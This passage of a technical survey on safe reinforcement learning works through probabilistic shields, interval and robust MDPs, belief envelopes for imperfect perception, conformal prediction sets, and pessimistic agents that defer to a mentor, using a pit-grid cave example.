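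A stricter $\delta$ solves the problem in this case but not in general. If the limit is 0.2, the agent may take either risky action but not both. But any $\delta$ up to about 0.53 allows both, and any higher value allows neither. If the safest action has no risk, the δ-shield blocks every action that has any, and is as strict as the classical shield.

The shield in this example keeps no record of the past. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for designers, using a similar chain of four steps and a risk limit of 0.1. At each step, action A is harmless and action B has a risk of 0.1, so a policy meets the limit if it takes B at most once. A shield could allow B whenever taking A from then on would keep the remaining risk within the limit. The agent could then take B four times, for a total risk of 0.34. Alternatively, the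 shield could allow B only if the agent hasn't taken it before, which requires memory.

Shields without memory are still in use. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) keep the calculation manageable by ignoring the risk an agent has already taken. They acknowledge that the agent may then reach a state where no action meets the threshold. There, their shield allows only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

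In both chains, memory is enough if the agent doesn't choose at random, because a run can then continue without harm in only one way and the shield has recorded every earlier choice that matters. Memory is not enough when chance can lead to different rooms, and the shield then needs a rule for the rooms it has no record of.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues counts the agent as having acted as safely as possible on every branch that didn't occur. It adds up the extra risk of the agent's choices on the branch that did:

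$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} P_k\,[\,r(d_k) - m(s_k)\,]$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $m(s_k)$ is the lowest risk any policy can achieve from there, $d_k$ is the agent's choice there (possibly random), and $P_k$ is the probability that a run reaches that point in the same way. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most the limit minus the unavoidable risk $m(\text{start})$.

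Take the example with two choices again, with a limit of 0.2. The unavoidable risk is 0.1, so the agent has 0.1 to spend. Suppose that at the first choice it tosses a coin between the risky action and the harmless one. The risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145$$

and the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, so the shield allows the coin toss.

Now suppose that the agent always takes the risky action at the second choice. If the coin chose the risky action and the agent survived, which happens with probability 0.45, the second choice adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 to the 0.045 from the first choice. The incurred risk is 0.0855, and the shield allows it. If the coin chose the harmless action, the second choice adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09, and the shield allows that too. But the policy's extra risk is 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305, and its total risk is 0.2305. The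 shield allows a policy that breaks the limit because it checks each branch separately against the same budget.

The excess can be much larger. With the two rooms and a limit of 0.5, the incurred risk of a harmful choice is 0.5 in either room. The optimistic shield therefore allows it in both, and an agent that always makes it is certain to come to harm. With a hundred rooms, each reached with probability 0.01, the same happens even if the limit is 0.01. The optimistic shield is permissive, and its safety guarantee is weak. It ensures only that, at every moment, some policy within the limit could have made the choices allowed so far on the current run.

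The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent acted as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones, and allows a choice if the total is at least the difference between the highest possible risk and the limit. In the example with two choices, that difference is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Taking the harmless action first lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the agent may take the risky action afterwards. Tossing a coin first would lower it by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks the toss and makes the agent take the harmless action. It would also block an agent that planned to take the risky action first and the harmless one second, though that policy has a risk of only 0.19.

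The pessimistic shield is safe, but in the two rooms it allows only the safe actions. An agent in the left room can't make up for what it might have done in the right one.

### Saturated shields

A safe shield can do better than this by deciding in advance where the agent may spend its risk. In the two rooms, it could allow the harmful action on the left and never on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without ceasing to be safe. For every number $q$ from 0 to 1, there is a saturated shield for the two rooms that allows the harmful action with probability up to $q$ on the left and up to $1-q$ on the right. The risk is then at most

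$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

None of these shields is more permissive than another, since each allows some policies that the others block. The risk limit therefore doesn't determine which shield to use, and someone has to choose how to divide the risk between the rooms.

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. For runs with no fixed length, their proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no way to build one, so they approximate it from records of what the agent has tried to do:

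1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next recorded proposal, together with the history that led to it.
3. Work out the highest risk that any agent could run if the shield allowed this proposal as well as the earlier ones.
4. If that is within the limit, add the proposal. Otherwise leave it out.

The order of the record affects which actions the shield allows. If the harmful action on the left comes first, the shield adds it and then rejects the harmful action on the right, because allowing both would raise the highest risk to 1.

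The shield can also start without any records and learn from each run, but it can allow new actions only after the run ends. If it updated at every step, it could approve the harmful action for an agent in the left room and also for the same agent in the right room, because it would make each approval without accounting for the other. The agent would then be certain to come to harm whichever room it was in, even though the shield in force at each step was safe.

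### How much the shields blocked

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries, the larger with 87,000 states. On each task, they tested three agents with three risk limits each. One agent was trained only for reward, one was trained to prefer safe choices, and one acted at random. The table gives the results for the reward-trained agent with a limit of 0.2 on two of the tasks.

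| Shield | Large drone task: risk | Choices allowed | Battery task: risk | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 16% | 0 | 77% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 16% | 0 | 77% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.14 | 92% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.59 | 97% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Built from records | 0.20 | 74% | 0.10 | 91% |
| Built from records, ignoring history | 0 | 16% | 0.16 | 92% |
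| Built while running | 0.20 | 73% | 0.06 | 87% |

The additive δ-shield blocks an action that raises the risk by more than a fixed amount. Heck and colleagues included it because every task could be done without risk, which made the original δ-shield as strict as the classical one throughout. With the additive version, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. On the battery task it blocked nothing, and the reward-trained agent's risk was 0.48 even with a limit of 0.01. On the large drone task it kept the risk within the limit of 0.2 while blocking less than any of the safe shields, but its construction did not guarantee this.

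Among the shields that kept to the limit, those built from records usually allowed the largest share of choices. On the large drone task, they raised this share from 16% to 74%, but only when they used the agent's history. The version that ignored history was as strict as the classical shield. On the battery task, ignoring history did no harm. The gains were much smaller with agents that acted at random, and the shields sometimes blocked more than necessary. On the battery task, the random agent's risk without a shield was 0.13, within the limit of 0.2, but the shield built from its records allowed only 84% of its choices. On the smaller drone task, the shield built from a million steps of a random agent allowed 72% of its choices, the same as the classical shield. The random agent's records were probably of little use because it seldom repeats a long path.

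The figures for the optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built while running come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while the others are exact calculations on the model. This difference probably explains why the battery agent has lower risk under the optimistic shield than with no shield, even though the optimistic shield blocked nothing. The comparison also measures how often a shield interfered, which isn't the same as how well the agent did its task.

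The extra computation was modest. On the large drone task, the shield built while running handled about 900 proposals a second, compared with 2200 for the classical shield. None of the shields used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. For most tasks, 40,000 recorded steps were enough to bring the share of allowed choices close to its final value.

### Declaring the split in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that a shield receives only the history and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask the agent for more. At every moment it has a safety level, which is the highest risk it may still run. Whenever it acts, it must also declare its safety level in each state that may come next. The shield accepts the declaration on two conditions:

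- The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the current level.
- No declared level is lower than the lowest risk achievable in that state.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can declare a level of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, then take the harmful action if it lands on the left. It can also declare 0.5 for both and take the harmful action half the time in either room. It can't declare 1 for both, because the average would exceed 0.5. Every policy in the table has a declaration that permits it, except the one that breaks the limit. The declaration gives the shield the information it lacked in the proof about what the agent may do in the room it doesn't enter.

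Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any agent that follows these rules stays within the limit, and that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit. They trained agents on six simulated tasks with limits from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. A shielded agent has more to learn because it must choose safety levels as well as actions. On two tasks where the direct route led through lava, it learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which took the direct route.

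An agent that declares a level of 1 for the left room commits itself to certain harm if it lands there, much like the rover that drove into a tunnel it had good reason to think was rocky. A designer who objects to that could cap the level in every state, but that would rule out some policies that meet the limit for the run as a whole.

*ProSh* (2025) also adds the remaining risk to the agent's state, but its theory concentrates on deterministic environments, where each action has only one outcome and the risk doesn't need to be divided. For random environments, it suggests learning a function to divide the risk among the next states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the declarations and extends the proofs to models that give only a range for each transition probability. The 2025 version of this method needs the exact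 probabilities to check an average, whereas the classical shield needs only the set of possible transitions.

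## When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

To check a step against a risk limit, an agent needs the step's hazard probability, which in the pit grid depends on the prior $p$. Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.2. It can keep every value in that range without treating any as more likely than another. Each value gives a probability distribution over worlds A to E, and statisticians call the resulting set of distributions a credal set. Like a set of worlds, a credal set is unweighted, but each of its members is a complete belief about the worlds.

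When an agent has a set of possible probability distributions, the usual rule is that an action must be acceptable under every one of them. An agent that wants a high score calculates each action's average score under each distribution and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. This is maximin again, applied to distributions instead of worlds.

### The pit grid with a range for p

Across this range, the hazard probability runs from 0.02 to 0.31 for [1,3] and from 0.86 to 0.99 for [2,2], so the agent can still choose [1,3] as the safer square.

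The agent can't decide in the same way whether to enter [1,3] at all. With a risk limit of 0.05, entering is acceptable only if $p$ is below about 0.026, so an agent that follows the rule goes home. Comparing the lowest average scores leads to the same choice. With the earlier estimates of what a survivor would find, entering [1,3] averages about 836 points if $p = 0.01$ and −74 if $p = 0.2$, while leaving scores zero.

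The range doesn't give its values weights, so an agent that uses it ignores some of the evidence. Two breezes are 23 times as likely if $p = 0.2$ as if $p = 0.01$, but the range still includes both values. The agent could use this evidence by giving each value of $p$ a probability, as in the earlier example with two kinds of cave, but then it would need a prior for $p$.

The comparison between the squares also assumes that they share one $p$. Suppose the rock varies, and each square has its own pit probability between 0.01 and 0.2. If the pit probability is 0.01 for [2,2] and 0.2 for the other two squares, the hazard probability is 0.20 for [2,2] and 0.84 for [1,3]. If the two values are swapped, the hazard probability is almost 1 for [2,2] and about 0.01 for [1,3]. The agent no longer knows which square is safer, although each pit probability has the same bounds as before.

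### Robust and interval models

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single list. In the most common kind, the interval MDP, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. An interval POMDP can have such ranges for its observation probabilities as well as its transition probabilities.

The probability ranges limit one another because the probabilities must add up to one. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent wants to reach the first state, its worst case is a probability of 0.6, not 0.5, because the second state's probability can't exceed 0.4.

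Badings and colleagues use these models to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A car that accelerates with the same force each time won't always reach the same speed, and more measurements won't remove that variation. If its designers know only that it weighs between 950 and 1050 kg, they can remove that uncertainty by weighing it. Until they do, they have no reason to call one weight in the range more probable than another. An interval MDP uses probabilities for the first kind of uncertainty and ranges for the second.

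If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of MDPs that fit the ranges, the standard aim is the policy that does best in its own worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}^M_\pi[\text{total reward}]$$

Researchers often describe this as a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time if the ranges for different states and actions are independent of one another, a condition called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. But assuming rectangularity when it is false can make the agent too cautious. In the pit grid, the assumption replaces one unknown $p$ with a separate one for each square, so the agent guards against caves that it knows don't exist.

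It also matters whether the unknown probabilities stay the same during a run. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone that drifts with an unknown but fixed probability because of a dented blade, and with a changing probability because of wind. In a rectangular robust MDP, the worst case is equally bad whether the probabilities are fixed or changing. The paper proves that the two worst cases can differ when the agent can't see its state, so a designer has to decide which kind of uncertainty the probability ranges describe.

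### Ranges from data

A designer can calculate the ranges from records using a method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose 4 of 20 squares in other caves had pits. The 95% interval for $p$ then runs from 0.06 to 0.44. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which the chance of finding four or more pits is only 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the chance of finding four or fewer is only 2.5%. Whatever the true $p$, intervals made this way contain it at least 95% of the time. With 40 pits in 200 squares, the interval narrows to 0.15–0.26.

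If none of the 20 squares had a pit, the interval would be 0 to 0.17, and no number of clear squares would bring the upper end down to 0. Data alone therefore can't show which transitions are impossible, and a classical shield requires that information. One remedy, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adopt in their work on robust shields, is to assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, a possible transition has less than a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 trials.

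A model with many unknown probabilities needs a wider interval for each one, because any interval may miss the true value and the chances of a miss add up. A system with 16 states and 16 possible sensor readings has 256 probabilities to estimate. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are right, each one needs 99.98% confidence.

### A belief envelope

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such intervals for agents whose sensors make mistakes, such as a taxiing aircraft that judges its position on the runway with a camera and a neural network. The paper assumes that the designer knows exactly what each action does, but has to estimate from labelled images how often the network mistakes one position for another.

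They estimate the probability of each reading given each true state, not the probability of each state given a reading. An aircraft that steers differently from the one that collected the images will visit different positions. This changes how likely each position is after a given reading, but not how often the network errs at any one position.

Every choice of probabilities within the intervals gives a different Bayesian update, so the agent ends up with a set of beliefs. The exact set is hard to store because its number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal keep a simpler set that contains it, the belief envelope, which consists of a lowest and a highest probability for each state. At each step the program

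1. applies the known effects of the action to every belief in the envelope,
2. finds the lowest and highest probability that Bayes' rule could now give each state, allowing any reading probabilities within the intervals, and
3. stores these bounds as the new envelope.

Each bound comes from a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Bayes' rule isn't linear, so the program uses approximations that can enlarge the envelope but never shrink it.

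To judge actions, the method starts from an ordinary shield for an agent that can see its true state. For each state, that shield lists the acceptable actions. The score of action $a$ under belief $b$ is the total probability that $b$ gives to states where $a$ is on the list, and the new shield admits $a$ only if

$$\min_{b \,\in\, \text{envelope}} \text{score}(a, b) \ge \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold such as 0.95.

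Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states, between which the system never moves. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then receives a reading that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. State 1 comes out least probable if it started at 0.4 and the reading is as uninformative as the intervals allow:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.538$$

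It comes out most probable if it started at 0.6 and the reading is as informative as they allow:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.871$$

The new envelope is therefore 0.538 to 0.871. An action that is acceptable only in state 1 has a score of 0.538, so the shield admits it if $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it if $\beta$ is 0.6. An agent that took the middle of every range would estimate 0.73 and go ahead at either value of $\beta$. A shield based on supports would block the action at both values, because state 2 is still possible.

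If the same reading arrives again, the envelope moves up to between 0.67 and 0.97, and the shield admits the action at 0.6 as well. If the opposite reading arrives instead, the envelope becomes 0.13 to 0.77, wider than at the start. Part of that width arises because the method allows the sensor's error rates to change between readings. With fixed but unknown rates, the range would be 0.20 to 0.66. Scarbro and Mangal chose the more cautious version because it also protects an agent whose sensor's error rates do change, and because the exact calculation for fixed rates would have to go back over the whole history at each step.

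### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

If the intervals contain the true reading probabilities, the true belief is always inside the envelope, so any admitted action is acceptable with a probability of at least $\beta$. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability with which an acceptable action keeps the agent in the safe region for one more step. For an agent that starts in the safe region, Scarbro and Mangal proved that

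$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

The bound holds with probability $\lambda$, the confidence that all the intervals contain the true values. The designer must therefore set two probabilities, $\lambda$ for the data and another for the run.

Even with $\gamma = 1$, the bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With $\beta = 0.95$ it is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.28 after 25. With $\beta = 0.85$ it is 0.04 after 20 steps. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, the designer would have to set $\beta$ to 0.9974, and the shield might block almost every action.

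The proof assumes that the agent uses its whole allowance for error at every step and that every unacceptable action does harm at once. In simulations, the agents failed much less often than the bound allows, but a designer who needs a guarantee can't rely on that. The shield doesn't reduce the allowance after a risky step, so nothing in the method stops the risks from adding up.

### Robust shields with a risk budget

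A shield that accounts for the whole run avoids this decay. *Robust Shielding* keeps the declared safety levels from the earlier design by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, but requires the average of the declared levels to stay within the current level under the least favourable probabilities in the set.

In the two-room example with a risk limit of 0.5, suppose the agent knows only that it will land in the left room with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It can no longer declare a level of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, because the average could be 0.6, which is above the limit. It can declare up to 0.83 for the left and 0 for the right, since 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5. If the true probability of the left room is 0.5, the average is then only 0.42, and the agent leaves the rest of its limit unused because it doesn't know the true probability. It can also declare 0.5 for both rooms, which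 makes the average 0.5 whatever the probability is.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that their robust shield is both sound and optimal. Soundness means that any agent that follows the shield's rules meets the limit under every model in the set. Optimality means that no policy with this property earns more than the best shielded one, apart from an error that disappears if the computer works out the lowest achievable risks exactly. The second proof needs two further assumptions:

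- The safest policy must have a worst-case risk strictly below the limit.
- If the shield works with a simplified description of the states, the simplified history must still determine the real one.

When the ranges come from data, we can be as confident in both results as we are that the ranges contain the true probabilities. The narrower the ranges, the less reward the shielded agent can lose compared with an agent that knows the true model.

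With very little data, the ranges may be so wide that no policy meets the limit in the worst case, and then no shield can be built. The method also needs trials of the actions that matter for safety, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect these trials in a simulator.

### Shields that learn while the agent acts

Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent without such a simulator, which has to collect data while it acts. They assume it knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The agent starts with wide ranges for these probabilities and a shield based on them. It counts the transitions it observes and recomputes the ranges and the shield about every thousand episodes.

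The designer has to choose how the shield treats a range of probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a hazard with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.2. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it.

A robust shield can prevent the learning it depends on. It blocks actions that the agent has never tried along with those that have often gone wrong, because the upper end of the risk range is high for both. The agent then gets no data about the untried actions, and their ranges never narrow. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all its actions. The random steps may be harmful, so the agent gives up some protection during training to get a better shield later. Even with these steps, the robust shield in one simulated task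 kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, although there may have been a safer one.

They also tried a quicker way to narrow the ranges, which treats the starting range as if it were worth a certain number of observations. Suppose an agent in the cave starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.2 for $p$, gives it the weight of ten squares, and then sees 4 pits in 20 squares. The new lower end is (10 × 0.01 + 4) / 30 ≈ 0.14 and the new upper end is (10 × 0.2 + 4) / 30 = 0.2. This range is much narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.06 to 0.44 for the same data, but it is not guaranteed to contain the true value, because it depends on the starting range.

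### Sets that carry a probability

Another way to combine sets and probabilities is to keep a plain set of worlds and attach a probability that the real world is in it. Conformal prediction produces such sets from data. In the taxiing example, a designer could take 99 labelled images and score each by how badly the network did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true position. For a new image, the prediction set contains every position whose score would be no higher than the 95th lowest of the 99. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true position is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The true position is therefore in the set with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the network is, though a bad network produces larger sets.

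According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a prediction set, unlike a single prediction, gives the decision-maker no measure of how large the risk is. This suggests using maximin, which chooses the action whose worst outcome across the set is best. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof that whenever the real world is in the set, the outcome is at least as good as this worst case. So if the set contains the real world with probability 0.95, the agent does at least that well with probability at least 0.95.

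Maximin is therefore much less cautious when the set may omit some worlds. With $p = 0.2$, worlds A and C have a combined probability of 0.69, and [1,3] is clear in both. An agent that uses maximin over these two worlds enters [1,3] and survives with probability 0.69. With $p = 0.01$, the same two worlds have a combined probability of 0.98. With all five worlds in the set, the agent goes home for both values of $p$.

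The choice of worlds in the set matters as much as the set's probability. With $p = 0.2$, worlds A and D also have a combined probability of 0.69, but no square is clear in both, so the agent goes home. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) therefore designs the set with the decision in mind. It proves that maximin over the best such set is optimal for an agent that wants the highest score it can reach with a chosen probability, known in finance as value at risk. Maximin lacks this justification over a set that isn't designed this way. Like a limit on the probability of failure, the method ignores how bad things are in the worlds left out of the set.

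The 95% is an average over all the cases that may arise. For example, an agent in a cave with $p = 0.2$ feels two breezes near the start in 23% of runs. If its sets were right 78% of the time in these runs and every time in the others, they would still be right 95% of the time overall, but they would be wrong only in the position where the agent most needs them.

The guarantee also requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This can fail when the agent's actions affect what it sees next. A shield that changes how an aircraft steers may take it to positions that were rare in the labelled images, where the network is less accurate. Corrections exist for some changes of this kind, but Scarbro and Mangal argue that conformal sets would still perform poorly if the network's errors at a given position changed. Their own intervals allow for such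 a change only if they are wide enough to include it.

### The slide back towards maximin

Critics of worst-case planning can object that it leads back to the rule it was meant to improve. If the set contains every possible distribution over the worlds, it contains the one that gives all the probability to the worst world, so

$$\min_{P} \mathbb{E}_P[u(a,w)] = \min_{w} u(a,w)$$

and the agent is using maximin over worlds. A set need not be that large to have the same effect. If the agent knows that all squares share one $p$ but has no idea what it is, the hazard probability of [1,3] can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case of entering is certain death, and no prize is large enough to change that.

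How much of the objection remains depends on how much the agent knows. If the value $V$ of surviving the step is a fixed number, the table gives the lowest $V$ at which entering [1,3] is worthwhile in the worst case.

| What the agent knows about $p$ | Range of $p$ | Hazard probability of [1,3] | $V$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | no value is enough |
| 4 pits in 20 squares | 0.06 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 1,210 |
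| 40 pits in 200 squares | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.38 | 620 |
| the exact value | 0.2 | 0.31 | 450 |

So the excess caution shrinks as data accumulate, whereas maximin over worlds A to E gives the same answer no matter how many caves the agent has studied.

An agent can also learn during the run. In an example by Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state worth one point and the other to a bad state worth nothing. Either way, the agent then returns to the start and chooses again. It doesn't know which action is which. If it ignores its past, its best worst-case policy is to choose at random each time. If it remembers, it can guess once and from then on choose the action that leads to the good state. When each step counts for 10% less than the one before, guessing once guarantees an average of 4.29 points, and choosing at random each time guarantees 2.37. An agent that knew the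 right action from the start would score 4.74.

This works because the first wrong guess loses only a point. In the pit grid, a wrong guess about [1,3] is fatal, so the agent has to learn about $p$ somewhere safe. It can do that at the start of each cave, where it feels a breeze with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. This is 0.02 if $p = 0.01$ and 0.36 if $p = 0.2$. Suppose the agent has started in 20 caves of the same kind and felt no breeze in any of them. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a breeze is then 0 to 0.17, which puts $p$ below 0.09. If the agent now gets stuck in another cave of this kind, the worst-case hazard probability of [1,3] is 0.16 instead of 0.31.

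## Hazards that the model leaves out

An agent that feels no breeze at the start of 20 caves can conclude that pits are rare, but only if every pit gives off a breeze. Suppose that in some caves the air is still and the pits give off no breeze. In those caves, the lack of a breeze at the start is not evidence about pits, but an agent whose model leaves out still caves will keep treating it as evidence that pits are rare.

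### A cave without breezes

Suppose the agent is in a cave where the air is still, so pits cause no breeze, and each square has a pit with probability 0.2. The agent feels no breeze in [1,1]. Every possible world it considers obeys the rule that pits cause breezes in adjacent squares, so none has a pit in [1,2], and the agent concludes that stepping there is provably safe. The deduction is valid, but the breeze rule is false in this cave, and the true probability of a pit in [1,2] is still 0.2. If the agent survives, it feels no breeze there either, concludes that the next squares are also safe, and continues until it falls into a pit. Its chance of surviving ten new squares is about 11%.

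Adding probabilities doesn't help, because the textbook's prior gives probability zero to any layout that breaks the breeze rule. The agent therefore calculates a hazard probability of exactly 0 for [1,2]. Using a range of values for $p$ doesn't help either, because the model applies the breeze rule at every value in the range.

Evidence can't raise the agent's probability from zero either, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the probability and rescales the result. Suppose the agent has a slightly unreliable torch, and that seeing a pit next to a quiet square is 20 times as likely in a still cave as in an ordinary one, where such a sighting can only be a torch error. An agent that starts by giving still caves a probability of one in a million reaches 0.76 after five such sightings and 0.98 after six. An agent that starts at zero stays there and attributes every sighting to torch error.

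If the torch is never wrong, a single sighting contradicts every world in the ordinary agent's set. The set is then empty, and by the earlier definitions every action is both provably safe and certainly unsafe. An agent that uses probabilities has to divide by zero. A program can detect this failure and stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar check for an AI system that judges the actions of another AI. The judging system's risk estimates become undefined in a scenario with a probability of effectively zero, so it could reject any question whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result. This check would not have helped the agent in the still cave, because nothing it felt before it fell was improbable.

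A designer who thinks of still caves can add them to the set of worlds. Every unvisited square then has a pit in some world, no step into a new square is provably safe, and a shield that tolerates no risk keeps the agent at the start. Probabilities are more useful here. Suppose the agent gives still caves a prior of 0.02, with $p = 0.2$ in both kinds of cave. A quiet start is certain in a still cave and has probability 0.64 in an ordinary one, so

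$$P(\text{still} \mid \text{quiet start}) = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.64} \approx 0.031$$

and the hazard probability of [1,2] is 0.031 × 0.2 ≈ 0.006. But the designer had to invent the 0.02, and had to think of still caves in the first place. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have looked for ways to be careful about hazards that nobody has listed.

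### Planning for the worst of the likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a very large collection of world models. A world model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. The collection must be countable, which still leaves room for every world that a computer program could simulate. At each step the agent does the following:

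1. It updates the probability of each world model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the models in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen number β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest, which is maximin applied to world models.
4. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities. The mentor is a human or a policy that the designer already trusts. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero.

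In the cave example, the probability of an ordinary cave is 0.969 after a quiet start. With β = 0.95, the agent plans only for ordinary caves and treats [1,2] as safe. With β = 0.99, it also includes still caves and plans for a hazard probability of 0.2.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is anything a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action, such as "the agent enters [1,2]". For any such event $E$, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

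$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$ and $c_E$ is a positive number that depends on the event. The theorem has two conditions. The true model must be in the collection, with a prior above zero. The collection must also contain every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and recognising $E$ must fit within slightly tighter limits.

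The proof gives the true model a twin, $\mu_E$, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pays zero reward for ever.

1. A program for the twin needs only the program for $\mu$ and a check for $E$. The twin is therefore in the collection too, and $c_E$ is its prior divided by that of the true model.
2. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict the same things, so no evidence can separate them and the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$.
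3. Bad luck may lower the true model's probability, but the chance that it ever falls to one hundredth of its prior is at most 1%, and similarly for other fractions.
4. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is therefore probably always among the models that the agent plans for. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

The designer never has to describe the danger. If [1,2] hides a silent pit, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to enter it, even though nobody told it that pits can be silent. But "the agent enters [2,1]" is an equally simple event, so the agent is just as reluctant to enter [2,1], even if that square is safe. It waits for the mentor to go first, and the theorem does not guarantee the mentor's safety.

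If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.999995. To lower this requirement, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. If its probability has reached 0.9 by then, β = 0.99955 is enough.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. This requires that the agent's models of the mentor include the right one, and that its actual rewards never fall below some positive number. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

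These results put no limit on how long the agent takes to get there, and the agent can be computed only for very simple collections of models. In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he doesn't know how useful a highly pessimistic agent would be.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect without planning for a worst case. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If an action has a probability $q$ of leading to $-L$ forever, its value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. With $L = 1000$, a $q$ of 0.2% brings this bound just below −1. When no available action is worth more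 than −1, a mentor takes over.

The agent's own policy provably never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$. Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, so each extra bit doubles the $L$ that the designer needs for this guarantee. The proof shows that the constant $C$ exists but doesn't give its value.

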